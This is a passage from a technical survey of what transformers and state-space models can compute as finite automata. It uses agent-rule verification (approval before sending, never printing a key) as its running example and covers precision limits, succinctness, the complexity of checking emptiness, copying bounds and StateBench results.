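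Such an automaton may have far too many states to list. But because it exists, no fixed-precision model of these kinds can follow a rule on inputs of every length unless a finite machine can too. No finite machine can follow the rule with one approval per message, so a model can follow it at every length only if its precision grows with the input or it has memory outside the model. A chain of thought, intermediate text that the model writes and then reads, is not enough on its own.

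### Counting when precision grows

With enough precision, a transformer can use two attention layers to check the rule that each message needs its own approval. It assigns +1 to "approve", −1 to "send" and 0 to everything else. The first layer gives all tokens so far the same weight, so after n tokens the average of these values is the number of unused approvals divided by n. If the average is negative, the agent has sent more messages than people have approved. The second layer checks whether the average was negative at any point in the text.

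The smallest difference that matters in a text of length n is 1/n, so the model needs more bits of precision as the text gets longer. The number of bits only has to grow with the logarithm of n, since ten bits can distinguish 1,024 values and twenty bits about a million. At fixed precision, 1/n eventually rounds to zero, and the model can no longer distinguish one extra message from none.

A state-space model can count more directly, by adding 1 to a number in its state for each approval and subtracting 1 for each message. Alsmann and colleagues prove that diagonal models whose precision grows with the logarithm of the length of the text can also compare several counts. For example, they can recognize texts made of some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's, which no finite automaton can do. With a fixed number of bits, the counter eventually reaches its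 largest value and stops there.

Like the earlier Turing-completeness proofs, these theorems describe an idealized model. A real model can behave like the idealized one on very long inputs, since a 32-bit counter can count to about four billion. For inputs of realistic length, a surrogate can cap the count, as before.

### Writing down intermediate steps

A chain of thought lets a transformer store intermediate results. To solve parity, the model can read the button presses one at a time and write "on" or "off" after each. Each step then depends only on the last answer and the next press. The same method works for any finite automaton, including the one for the five folders, if the model can reliably find the two tokens it needs at each step.

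With unlimited steps, a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite control unit and a head that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one cell at a time. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the control unit's new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved.

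To continue, the transformer needs the symbol in the cell under the head. It finds the head's position by adding up the moves so far, with +1 for each move right and −1 for each move left. It then searches for the latest token that wrote to this position. If there is none, the cell still contains its original input symbol. In 2021 Pérez and colleagues published a proof that attention is Turing-complete.

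This construction also needs precision that grows with the number of steps, because otherwise the model could not distinguish positions that are far apart. Chain of thought alone does not make a finite-state model more powerful. Suppose the model's next-token probabilities depend only on the state of an automaton that has read the text so far. The state at the end of the input then determines the probabilities for the first token the model writes. That token and the old state determine the next state, and so on until the answer. Two inputs that lead to the same state therefore lead to the same distribution of answers, however long the model reasons.

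A fixed-precision softmax transformer of the kind Li and Cotterell describe cannot solve parity by generating intermediate steps only after it has processed the whole input. It would have to output intermediate answers as it processes the input, and it would need a way to find the most recent one.

External memory does not have this limitation. The program around the model can store data and find the right place in it, so the model only has to act as the control unit, which is a finite machine. For a deployed model with a fixed number format, external memory is the only realistic source of behavior that strictly resists finite abstraction.

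### Shortcuts and where they fail

An automaton reads one symbol at a time, while a transformer processes all tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it reproduces an automaton's states with far fewer layers than tokens.

They prove that a shortcut always exists if the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the text length. In the folder example, each swap can be written as a table that lists, for each of the five folders the draft could be in, the folder it will be in after the swap. The transformer can combine the tables of neighboring swaps into tables for pairs, then combine those into tables for groups of four, and so on until, after ten rounds, a single table covers 1,024 swaps. A million swaps take 20 rounds, so a deep model could in principle do this for any text that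 fits in its window.

Soluble automata have even shallower shortcuts, whose number of layers doesn't depend on the text length. For parity, one layer is enough. Attention adds up the button presses, and the small network after it determines whether the total is odd. But that network has to give the correct answer for every possible total, so it must either get larger as texts get longer or use a periodic function such as a sine.

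Transformers often learn shortcuts in training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best model from 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. Reaching this accuracy on permutations of five objects took deeper networks. Training was unstable, however, and some models got worse as it continued.

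The parity models were much less accurate on inputs unlike their training data. During training, half of the symbols were ones on average, and accuracy fell when the researchers changed this share. In 99.8% of random 100-bit sequences, the number of ones is between 35 and 65, so a model that adds up the ones has little chance to learn whether 80 is odd or even. Accuracy also varied with the number of ones in a way that fits this explanation. Accuracy fell sharply on longer sequences too. Shifting the positions at random during training helped but did not solve the problem. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, made no errors on the same tests.

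When Liu and colleagues trained the transformer to write down the automaton's state at each step and biased its attention toward recent tokens, it generalized perfectly to the longer sequences.

When a model has learned a shortcut, a surrogate can look more faithful than it is. The two-state parity automaton agrees almost perfectly with the trained model on inputs that resemble the training data, so a test on such inputs would suggest that the automaton is faithful. On unusual or longer inputs, the automaton still gives the right answer but the model doesn't, so the automaton no longer describes the model well.

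### Limits that depend on an unproved conjecture

Some of the limits hold only if two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1, are different. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows logarithmically with the input length. NC1 includes every regular language and all of TC0. Most theorists believe that it also includes problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved this.

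The conjecture matters because diagonal state-space models, and transformers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, can solve only problems in TC0. The folder problem is one of the hardest in NC1, so if it were in TC0, the two classes would be equal. Liu and colleagues conclude that a transformer with a constant number of layers, polynomial width and logarithmic precision cannot track automata of this kind at every length unless TC0 = NC1.

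*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark* proves that transformers with logarithmic precision whose attention averages over all equally good matches can track every soluble automaton. The claim that they can track no others depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

The limits at fixed precision don't depend on the conjecture. Neither parity nor the folder rule is star-free, so fixed-precision transformers, with either softmax or hard attention, cannot follow either rule at every length. The proof that diagonal state-space models fail on parity is also unconditional.

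Whether TC0 equals NC1 appears to be still open in early December 2026, although complexity theory is changing quickly. In November, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls it the most important result of the year in his field so far, but writes that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC0 and NC1. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, however, expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long.

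Expert confidence that TC0 ≠ NC1 is not a safe substitute for a proof. Aaronson recalls that colleagues were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast computers can multiply large matrices, was 2. OpenAI has since proved that it is 9/4. Anyone ruling out a behavior because a transformer cannot compute it should therefore check whether the argument depends on TC0 ≠ NC1. Even if it does, and the conjecture is true, the limit applies to inputs of unbounded length, so a model may still show the behavior on every input that fits in its context window.

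### Tests on longer inputs

Even if a theorem shows that an architecture can represent a language, training may not find that representation. Researchers test this by training models on short sequences and evaluating them on longer ones. Li and Cotterell did so for a range of languages, only some of which transformers can represent according to their theory. Their transformers were 100% accurate on longer inputs for every language in that subset. They consistently made errors on the others, whatever the learning rate or random seed.

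*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark* introduces a harder test, the November 2026 benchmark StateBench. Each problem gives several variables starting values and then updates them between 8 and 64,000 times, and the model has to work out the final values. The researchers first generate a problem in which some steps swap two variables and others overwrite one, then derive three easier versions from it. One replaces the swaps with additions modulo a number, another overwrites variables with constants, and the easiest only assigns variables their own starting values. All four versions have the same number of variables and the same update positions, so differences in accuracy come mainly from the type of update.

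The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of up to 256 changes and tested them on sequences up to 250 times as long:

| Model | Constants, overwriting and modular addition | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position encodings | Fails soon after the training length | Does not fully learn even the training lengths |
| Transformer with rotary position encodings | Works to roughly 10 times the training length | Does not fully learn even the training lengths |
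| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | Perfect at all lengths | Fails soon after the training length |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | Perfect at all lengths | Works to roughly 10 times the training length |

Hybrids of transformer and Gated DeltaNet layers behaved much like Gated DeltaNet alone.

The transformers did worse than expected from the theory. They failed at long lengths even with constants, the level that fixed-precision softmax attention can represent and on which Li and Cotterell found perfect generalization. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different tasks and training methods, but together they show that a model that can represent a solution won't necessarily learn it. Gated DeltaNet with β up to 1 did better than expected on modular addition, which led the researchers to look for the parity construction that relies on rounding.

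Some problems are hard partly because of their sensitivity, which the researchers measure as the number of steps at which changing a variable could change the final result. Parity is more sensitive than overwriting because every button press matters, whereas in overwriting only the last write to each variable does. Models had more trouble with the more sensitive swap problems, and ordering the training examples by increasing sensitivity barely helped. The researchers also measured sensitivity in CruxEval, a collection of short Python programs. Many had very high sensitivity and many had very low, so the harder kinds of tracking also occur outside artificial puzzles.

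### Results for current models

Models not specially trained for the task did worse. Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and its hybrid counterpart did well with constants. With overwriting, their accuracy reached only about 90% and fell as sequences got longer. With swaps, they did no better than chance (20%, since each question has five possible answers) at any sequence length.

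These figures are for the best of six ways of presenting each problem, and the wording made a large difference. Small models were almost perfect on one version of the constants task but close to chance when the same changes appeared as edits to named spreadsheet cells. An automaton that treats both versions alike cannot be faithful to such a model, even if it is faithful to the rule, so a surrogate has to specify which wordings it covers.

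StateBench also tests four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They had to produce the final values instead of choosing among five answers. All four did well with constants and overwriting. They also did well with modular addition and swaps on short inputs, but fell to chance level somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens and scored close to zero on the hardest problems.

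A model that can run code could solve all of these problems with a few lines of Python, so the scores are weak evidence of what an agent with tools can do. They matter for an agent that must track from its context alone whether it has permission to send. If a button turns that permission on and off, an automaton for the rule needs only an "off" state, an "on" state and a state for violations. The automaton would still track the permission correctly in a long log, but if the log were long enough, the agent might do no better than chance.

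## Finite abstractions that are too large to build or check

Every fixed-precision transformer has an equivalent finite automaton, but the automaton can be far larger than the transformer. Theorists call this a difference in succinctness, meaning that one formalism can describe the same language with a smaller description than another. For example, decimal notation is more succinct than tally marks because writing one million takes seven digits but a million tally marks.

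Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that the smallest automaton equivalent to a transformer can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. For every n, they construct a transformer whose size is polynomial in n and whose smallest equivalent automaton has more than 2^(2^n) states.

### Checking a counter with attention

The transformers in this proof use hard attention, which takes information only from the position that matches best. If several earlier positions match equally well, the transformers use the most recent one.

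Bergsträßer and colleagues start with a transformer that accepts a text only if it counts from 0000 to 1111 in binary. A letter and the separator # follow each number, so a text might begin 0000a#0001b#0010a#. A rule also limits which letters can come after one another. For example, only a "b" may follow an "a".

To check the count, the transformer collects the four bits before each #, using one attention step per bit. It then compares them with the four bits from the previous #. The new number is one higher if, reading from the right, every 1 before the first 0 has become a 0, that first 0 has become a 1, and all other bits are the same. For example, when 0011 becomes 0100, the two 1s on the right become 0s, the next 0 becomes a 1, and the leftmost bit stays the same. One more attention step compares each letter with the one before it.

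Every text this transformer accepts has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols in total. With n bits, an accepted text has 2^n blocks of n + 2 symbols each. A 20-bit version needs only 16 more steps to collect the bits, plus a longer comparison, but the shortest text it accepts has about 23 million symbols.

### Using the counter as an address

So far the gap is only exponential. The proof makes it doubly exponential by letting the count restart at zero whenever it reaches its maximum. Each pass through the numbers is then one row of a grid, and the number in each block gives its column. Tiles replace the letters. A tile is a square with a label on each edge, and a tiling is correct if touching edges always have the same label.

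The transformer compares a tile with its left neighbor by attending one block back. The neighbor in the previous row is as many blocks back as there are columns, but attention can reach it in a single step. The attention score is the number of bits on which two column numbers agree, so the best match is a block with the same column number, and the most recent such block is in the previous row. The transformer also checks the edges of the grid and the final tile.

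A correct tiling can represent a Turing machine's computation. Each row shows the machine's tape at one step, and the next row shows it one step later. Because a step changes the tape only at the machine's head, comparing neighboring tiles is enough to check that every step is legal.

The Turing machine in the proof is also a binary counter, but with 2^n bits. It writes 2^n zeros on its tape and then keeps adding 1 until the tape contains only ones. To add 1, it moves from left to right, turning ones into zeros, until it reaches a zero, which it turns into a one. The machine goes through all 2^(2^n) binary numbers of this length, so a correct tiling has at least 2^(2^n) rows. With n = 3, the tape counter has eight bits and the grid has at least 256 rows.

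The transformer can be small because the text contains the large number, and the transformer only has to check that neighboring tiles fit together.

### From long texts to large automata

If an automaton with s states accepts any text, it accepts one with fewer than s symbols. While reading a text of s or more symbols, it visits some state twice. If we cut out the text between the two visits, the automaton still ends in the same accepting state. We can repeat this until fewer than s symbols are left. Since the transformer accepts no text shorter than 2^(2^n) symbols, an equivalent automaton needs more than 2^(2^n) states.

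For n = 5, that is more than 2^32 states, or about 4.3 billion. With ten symbols, the transition table would take about 200 gigabytes, which a large server can hold. For n = 10, the automaton needs more than 2^1024 states, or about 1.8 × 10^308, which no computer could store. If the transformer's size grew with the cube of n, it would be only eight times as large for n = 10 as for n = 5.

In practice, no deployed model could read the texts in this proof. Even for n = 4, the grid has at least 65,536 rows of 16 blocks, and each block has at least six symbols, so the shortest accepted text is over six million symbols long. A model with a context window of one million tokens would reject every text it could read, and a single-state automaton can do the same.

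But looking up blocks by column number requires a large automaton even on much shorter texts. For example, suppose a grid has 10-bit column numbers and two kinds of tile, and the rule that every row must repeat the one before it replaces the Turing machine. Two rows take 24,576 symbols, which easily fits in a million-token window. Any two different first rows are distinguishable, just like two different keys in users' prompts, so an automaton for this rule needs at least 2^1024 states, one for each possible first row.

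### Recurrent networks and temporal logic

The gap between transformers and recurrent networks, including state-space models, is only exponential. A fixed-precision recurrent network that stores D numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states, so it needs more than 2^n bits of memory to have more than 2^(2^n) states. For n = 10, that is just over 128 bytes, so a recurrent network that matches the transformer could still be small, even though it would have too many states to list. For n = 40, the network would need over 137 gigabytes.

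Bergsträßer and colleagues also compare transformers with linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers use to write specifications for model checkers. LTL has operators such as "at some earlier point" and "since". If people can withdraw an approval, for example, the condition for sending mail is "no withdrawal since an approval". A transformer can check this in one attention step by finding the most recent approval or withdrawal and testing which it is. Any LTL formula has an equivalent transformer that is at most polynomially larger.

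In the other direction, some transformers require exponentially larger formulas, but none requires more than an exponential increase. The numbers inside these transformers fit in polynomially many bits, so each layer can produce at most exponentially many different vectors. For each vector, the proof builds a formula that is true exactly where the layer outputs it. An attention step becomes a statement that some earlier position contains a certain vector, that no earlier position matches better, and that no later one matches equally well.

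An earlier translation from transformers to LTL could produce a formula doubly exponential in the size of the transformer. The new translation produces one that is at most exponential. Turning an LTL formula into an automaton adds one more exponential, so an automaton of doubly exponential size is always enough. The grid transformers therefore need automata roughly as large as any hard-attention transformer can require.

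### The cost of checking a transformer directly

An engineer could skip the automaton and try to verify the transformer itself. The basic question is then emptiness, which means whether the transformer accepts any text at all. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) explain in *The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers* why many verification tasks include this question. For example, to verify that a transformer accepts only texts containing a key from some list, an engineer checks whether it accepts any text without such a key. Engineers may also want to know whether two transformers are equivalent, for instance whether a compressed copy accepts exactly the same texts as the original.

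Both questions are easy for a deterministic automaton that fits in memory. Testing emptiness, for example, only takes a search through its states.

For hard-attention transformers, emptiness and equivalence are both EXPSPACE-complete. A computer can decide them using memory exponential in the size of the transformer, and they are at least as hard as every other problem solvable with that much memory. Deciding whether a set of tiles can correctly fill a grid with 2^n columns and any number of rows is also EXPSPACE-complete. For any such set, one can quickly build a transformer that accepts exactly the correct tilings, so a fast test for emptiness would also solve the tiling problem quickly. Equivalence is at least as hard as emptiness, because one can test whether a transformer accepts nothing by checking whether it is equivalent to one that rejects everything.

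Emptiness becomes easier to decide if the transformer attends only to earlier positions and always uses the earliest of several equally good matches. It is then in NEXP, the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in exponential time.

This restricted type recognizes the same languages as the fixed-precision softmax transformers that Li and Cotterell studied. The doubly exponential lower bound from Bergsträßer and colleagues applies to hard attention. They leave open how succinct fixed-precision softmax transformers are, which matters because real models use softmax.

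### When precision can grow without limit

If a transformer can use more precise numbers for longer texts, emptiness can become undecidable, so no algorithm can correctly determine for every transformer whether it accepts any text. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves this for softmax transformers with only two attention layers and no position encodings.

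The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists.

Let x be the number of a's in a text, y the number of b's, and m the total length. If attention gives every position the same weight, a transformer can compute the averages x/m and y/m. To multiply x and y, it puts y/m at every "a" and zero everywhere else, then averages again to get xy/m². By adding terms of this kind, it can test whether the letter counts solve a given equation. The transformer therefore accepts at least one text if and only if the equation has a solution.

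Equations of higher degree would need more layers, but adding variables can turn any polynomial equation into a system of quadratic equations, so two layers are enough. The 2026 paper *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* notes that the case of one softmax layer is still open.

The smallest whole-number solution to a simple equation can be very large. Suppose a transformer accepts a text of x "a"s and y "b"s if x² = 61y² + 1 and the text contains at least one "b". The smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, so the shortest text it accepts has almost two billion letters. A tester who tried every shorter text would find none that the transformer accepts. Mathematicians have a method for solving this type of equation, but no method works for all polynomial equations.

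Sälzer and colleagues had already proved undecidability for a more complex type of transformer that uses position encodings, even when precision grows only logarithmically with text length. They also identify two restrictions that make emptiness decidable: limiting the text length, and combining a fixed number format with position encodings that repeat periodically. The second restriction puts the problem in NEXP.

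| Transformer | Precision | Difficulty of emptiness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention that can use the most recent match | Fixed | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Hard attention to earlier positions, using the earliest match | Fixed | In NEXP |
| Softmax or hard attention, periodic position encodings | Fixed | In NEXP |
| Softmax attention, two layers | Unbounded | Undecidable |
| Any computable encoder, with a length limit | Any | Decidable, but can be NP-hard or NEXP-hard |

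In the last row, the difficulty depends on how one measures the problem's size. The problem can be NP-hard if a limit of one million tokens adds a million to the size, and NEXP-hard if the limit adds only its number of digits.

### Rice's theorem and unlimited reasoning

By Rice's theorem, every nontrivial property of what a program computes is undecidable, just as emptiness is. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. The theorem applies to any type of system that can run arbitrary programs.

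The earlier Turing machine construction shows that transformers with a chain of thought belong to this type if the length of the chain and the precision are both unlimited. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extends this result from hard attention to softmax attention with relative position encodings, which give the distances between tokens.

No algorithm can decide, for every such transformer, whether it ever prints a certain secret key. Given any program, we could build a transformer that runs the program step by step in its chain of thought and prints the key if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that could decide whether each transformer ever prints the key could therefore also decide whether each program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The same argument works for "never sends before approval".

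The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving such a property for a particular system. If a filter removes the key from every output, the complete system never prints it, whatever the transformer computes. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow writes that despite Rice's theorem, people knew how most well-designed programs worked, or at least how they were supposed to work, but that we don't understand neural networks this way.

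Rice's theorem also does not apply if the chain of thought has a length limit. One can run the model to find out whether it prints the key within 10,000 tokens of a given prompt under greedy decoding. Checking every possible prompt is difficult because there are so many.

### Worst cases and trained models

An EXPSPACE-complete problem has some very hard instances, but many others may be easy. The proofs use transformers constructed by hand to be as hard to verify as possible. They show that no efficient method works for every transformer, but not whether a particular trained model is hard to verify.

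It is still unclear whether training produces anything like the grid transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether transformers can learn such succinct solutions. In one experiment, Sälzer and colleagues trained softmax transformers to decide whether the number of b's in a text was at most the number of a's, or at most its square, cube, fourth or fifth power. After training on texts of up to 500 letters, the models were at least 99% accurate on new texts of the same lengths and 94% to 97% accurate on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters.

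So transformers can learn to compare counts in nonlinear ways, but this is much easier than checking a grid. A model can compare counts quite accurately even if its counts are slightly off, whereas a grid transformer has to check every block exactly. The transformers in StateBench failed on sequences much longer than those in training, which is further evidence against learned counters that stay exact over enormous lengths. Models seem more likely to learn to look up an earlier item by its label, and the example with repeated rows shows that this alone can require a huge automaton.

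Practical tools can also do much better than the worst case suggests. Fortnow describes NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches, because current tools can solve or approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems. For neural networks, progress has mostly been on feed-forward networks, which have no attention and take inputs of fixed size. Developers of verification tools for these networks compete every year, but transformers are still mostly too hard to verify. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode large counters and are therefore easier to verify.

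### What the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some of these limits are proved, while others depend on conjectures. Algorithms with exponential memory can provably solve problems that algorithms with polynomial memory cannot (PSPACE ≠ EXPSPACE). Therefore, no algorithm that uses only polynomial memory can decide emptiness for every hard-attention transformer. Polynomial time is not enough either, because a program cannot use more memory than it has time to write to. Any algorithm for the problem provably takes exponential time on some instances.

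Bergsträßer and colleagues go further and say that the problem takes doubly exponential time under standard assumptions. Nobody has proved these assumptions, and in October 2026 a similar well-known conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant.

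An OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The exponent is roughly n log log n / √(log n), as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, and a Claude model found its core algorithm without human input.

Any lower bound for verification that assumed the hypothesis has lost its support, although the bound could still be true and have a different proof. The doubly exponential bound relies on a different assumption, about how much time solving problems that need exponential memory takes, and the new algorithms don't refute that assumption.

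They do slightly improve the known time bounds for problems in NEXP, such as emptiness for the restricted transformers. Ignoring constants, an ordinary computer can now simulate 2^n steps of a nondeterministic machine in 2^(2^n (log n)³ / √n) steps instead of 2^(2^n), which is still doubly exponential.

The refutation has no practical effect on verification tools. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm only performs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established practical method for solving satisfiability problems.

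A proof that P = NP would matter more, at least in theory. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) shows that certifying that a two-layer transformer never produces a given output is co-NP-complete when text length is limited, so P = NP would imply a polynomial-time algorithm for it. P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow advised readers in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect AI to settle it soon. Even if P = NP, deciding emptiness for hard-attention transformers without a length limit would take exponential time in the worst case.

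## Copying and recalling text from the context

Language models often have to repeat a name, an account number or a whole paragraph from their prompt word for word. A finite-state machine that does this must be in a different state after reading each text it might have to repeat. The number of states therefore grows exponentially with the length of the text, and allowing the machine some mistakes hardly reduces it.

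### Copying random text

Suppose the input is L random tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens, and a machine has to copy them in order. Once it has read the input, its output depends only on its state. A machine with b bits of memory has 2^b states, so it can produce at most 2^b different outputs. There are V^L possible inputs, so the machine copies at most a fraction 2^b / V^L of them correctly. To copy half of them, it needs at least L log₂ V − 1 bits.

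*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) proves this bound for every model with a fixed-size state, no matter how many parameters the model has or how long it takes to update its state.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each random token takes 15.6 bits to store. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits, enough for 2,050 tokens. If the text is one token longer, the model can correctly copy at most about one in 42,000 of the possible texts.

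A model checker that goes through states one at a time reaches its limit much sooner. A machine with a billion states cannot reliably copy even two tokens, because there are 2.5 billion possible pairs. Copying ten tokens takes about 10^47 states.

Copying is hardest to abstract when the text is random. If an agent always repeats one of 1,000 form letters, the machine only has to store which letter it is and how much of it the agent has written.

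### Recalling facts with some errors

A model often needs only one item from a long list. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, studies prompts that contain n pairs of a key and a value, such as names and phone numbers, followed by one of the keys. The model has to output the matching value. Because the question comes last, the model must store all the values until then. If it answers every possible question correctly with probability at least 1 − ε, then

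n ≤ q / ((1 − ε) log₂ V − 1)

where q is the number of bits in the state and V is the number of possible values.

The proof compares how much information the state can hold with how much the answers require. A state of q bits contains at most q bits of information about the values, and by the data-processing inequality, computing an answer from the state cannot add any. Fano's inequality implies that an answer that is correct with probability 1 − ε must contain at least (1 − ε) log₂ V − 1 bits about the true value. The values are independent, so these amounts add up over the n pairs, and the total cannot exceed q.

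A state-space model with 64 layers that each store 16 × 2,560 numbers of 16 bits has a state of about 42 million bits, or five megabytes. With 50,000 possible values and 99% accuracy, each pair takes about 14.5 bits, so the model can recall at most 2.9 million pairs. Those pairs would fill at least 5.8 million tokens, so the bound hardly restricts such a model at current context lengths.

A finite automaton needs at least 289 bits of memory, or about 10^87 states, to recall 20 pairs with 99% accuracy. Even if half of its answers may be wrong, it needs at least 136 bits, or about 10^41 states.

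Zhou's formula gives no useful bound for yes-or-no values, because the subtracted 1 cancels the single bit that each value contains. A sharper form of Fano's inequality does give one. Suppose the mail agent needs a separate permission for each of 100 recipients, and each permission is equally likely to be granted or refused. A surrogate that gets each permission right 90% of the time needs at least 0.53 bits per recipient, or 53 bits in total, which requires about 9 × 10^15 states.

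An engineer who only wants to check the rule can avoid this by checking one recipient at a time. A three-state automaton can check that the agent writes to Ann only after somebody has approved mail to Ann, and 100 such automata cover all the recipients.

The triangle in Zhou's title consists of three properties that no model can combine: constant computation per token, a state of constant size, and recall that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Zhou classifies 52 architectures and finds that each has at most two of these properties. But the proof never uses the limit on computation, because a state of constant size already rules out recall that grows with the text. The limit matters only if the model can reread the prompt from outside storage when the question arrives. Rereading doesn't help a surrogate, because a model checker has to count that storage as part of the state.

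### How a small transformer copies long strings

A transformer can copy long texts because what it stores grows with the text. The transformer itself can be small. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies by looking up n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens).

Suppose the text is "c a d b e a f" and n is 2. The transformer has written "c a d" so far, so its last two tokens are "a d". It finds "a d" in the original, where "b" comes next, and writes "b". With n = 1 it could get stuck after writing "a", because "a" occurs twice in the original, followed once by "d" and once by "f".

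In the transformer's first layer, attention collects the n-gram before each position. In the second, it compares the n most recent tokens with all of these n-grams and copies the token that follows the match. The first n tokens of the copy have no complete n-gram before them, so the transformer finds them by position.

The method can fail only if some n-gram occurs more than once in the text. For random text, this has probability below L²/V^n. For a text of 1,000 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, that is below 8.5% when n = 5 and below one in 100 million when n = 10. Increasing n by one allows a text about five times as long at the same error rate, while the transformer's width grows only in proportion to n. The length of text the transformer can copy therefore grows exponentially with its size.

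An automaton that copies every 1,000-letter text needs at least 26^1000 states (about 10^1415). Real models routinely copy text, as this small transformer does.

Nishikawa and Suzuki (2024), in *State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection*, prove that two-layer state-space models can copy texts even if their number of parameters grows far more slowly than the length of the text. This is compatible with the copying bound because the result concerns the number of parameters, not the number of bits in the state. The models in the proof use a convolution (a weighted sum over recent tokens) whose window is as long as the whole input, so the input has to remain available.

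### Copying experiments from 2024

Jelassi and colleagues also trained transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The models had about 160 million parameters each. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn the task. An LSTM with 40 million parameters did not learn it at all.

In another test, the models trained on strings of up to 50 letters and then had to copy longer ones. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The transformers' accuracy declined more gradually and depended on how they encoded positions. With the encoding from the theoretical construction, in which some attention heads see only the last few tokens, a transformer copied strings of up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

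To test whether this transformer had learned to look up n-grams, the researchers put repeated sequences into the strings. Repeated sequences of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy fell with sequences of five or more. The transformer therefore seems to have looked up sequences of about five letters.

The same difference appeared in models trained on ordinary text. The researchers gave Pythia transformers and Mamba models a phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer (410 million parameters) did better than the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion). In a copying test with shuffled words, the largest Mamba model did not copy any 300-token text perfectly. Its state had enough bits to store a text of that length, so the copying bound cannot explain this failure.

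Fixed-state models did much better when they saw the n-gram to look for before the text. Mamba and the LSTM then remained perfect on strings longer than those in training, because they could ignore everything that did not match. A surrogate can also ignore irrelevant text if the engineer fixes the question in advance, as with the test key earlier.

### How Mamba stores facts

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how Mamba recalls pairs of keys and values. A short convolution first combines each token with the one before it, which joins each value to its key. The model represents the key as a vector of N numbers and the value as a vector of D numbers, multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and adds the resulting N × D table to its state. To retrieve a value, it multiplies the state by the key's vector.

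If the vectors of different keys were perpendicular, this would return the right value with no interference from the other facts. That is possible when N and D are both as large as the vocabulary, which is impractical. With smaller vectors, different keys overlap slightly, and every other stored fact adds some noise to the answer. Koren and colleagues prove that recall succeeds with high probability if N × D grows in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and that no model can do fundamentally better.

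They found the same mechanism in trained models. The state looked meaningless at first, but when they converted it back into vocabulary terms, it showed a table of the keys and values in the prompt. They also derived a formula for the probability of correct recall:

p ≈ Φ(x − √(2 ln V)), with x = √(ND / (aF + N))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, F is the number of facts and a is a constant. In tests on models of many sizes, for example with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 16 facts, the formula matched simplified linear versions of Mamba well, and it matched the full model after a constant was adjusted. For that vocabulary, the formula predicts 50% accuracy at x = 3.7 and 98% at x = 5.7. Raising accuracy from 50% to 98% therefore requires D to be about 2.4 times as large.

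In this task half the vocabulary serves as values, so each value needs 9 bits of memory. An automaton that recalls 16 facts perfectly needs at least 144 bits, or about 2 × 10^43 states, just to store the values.

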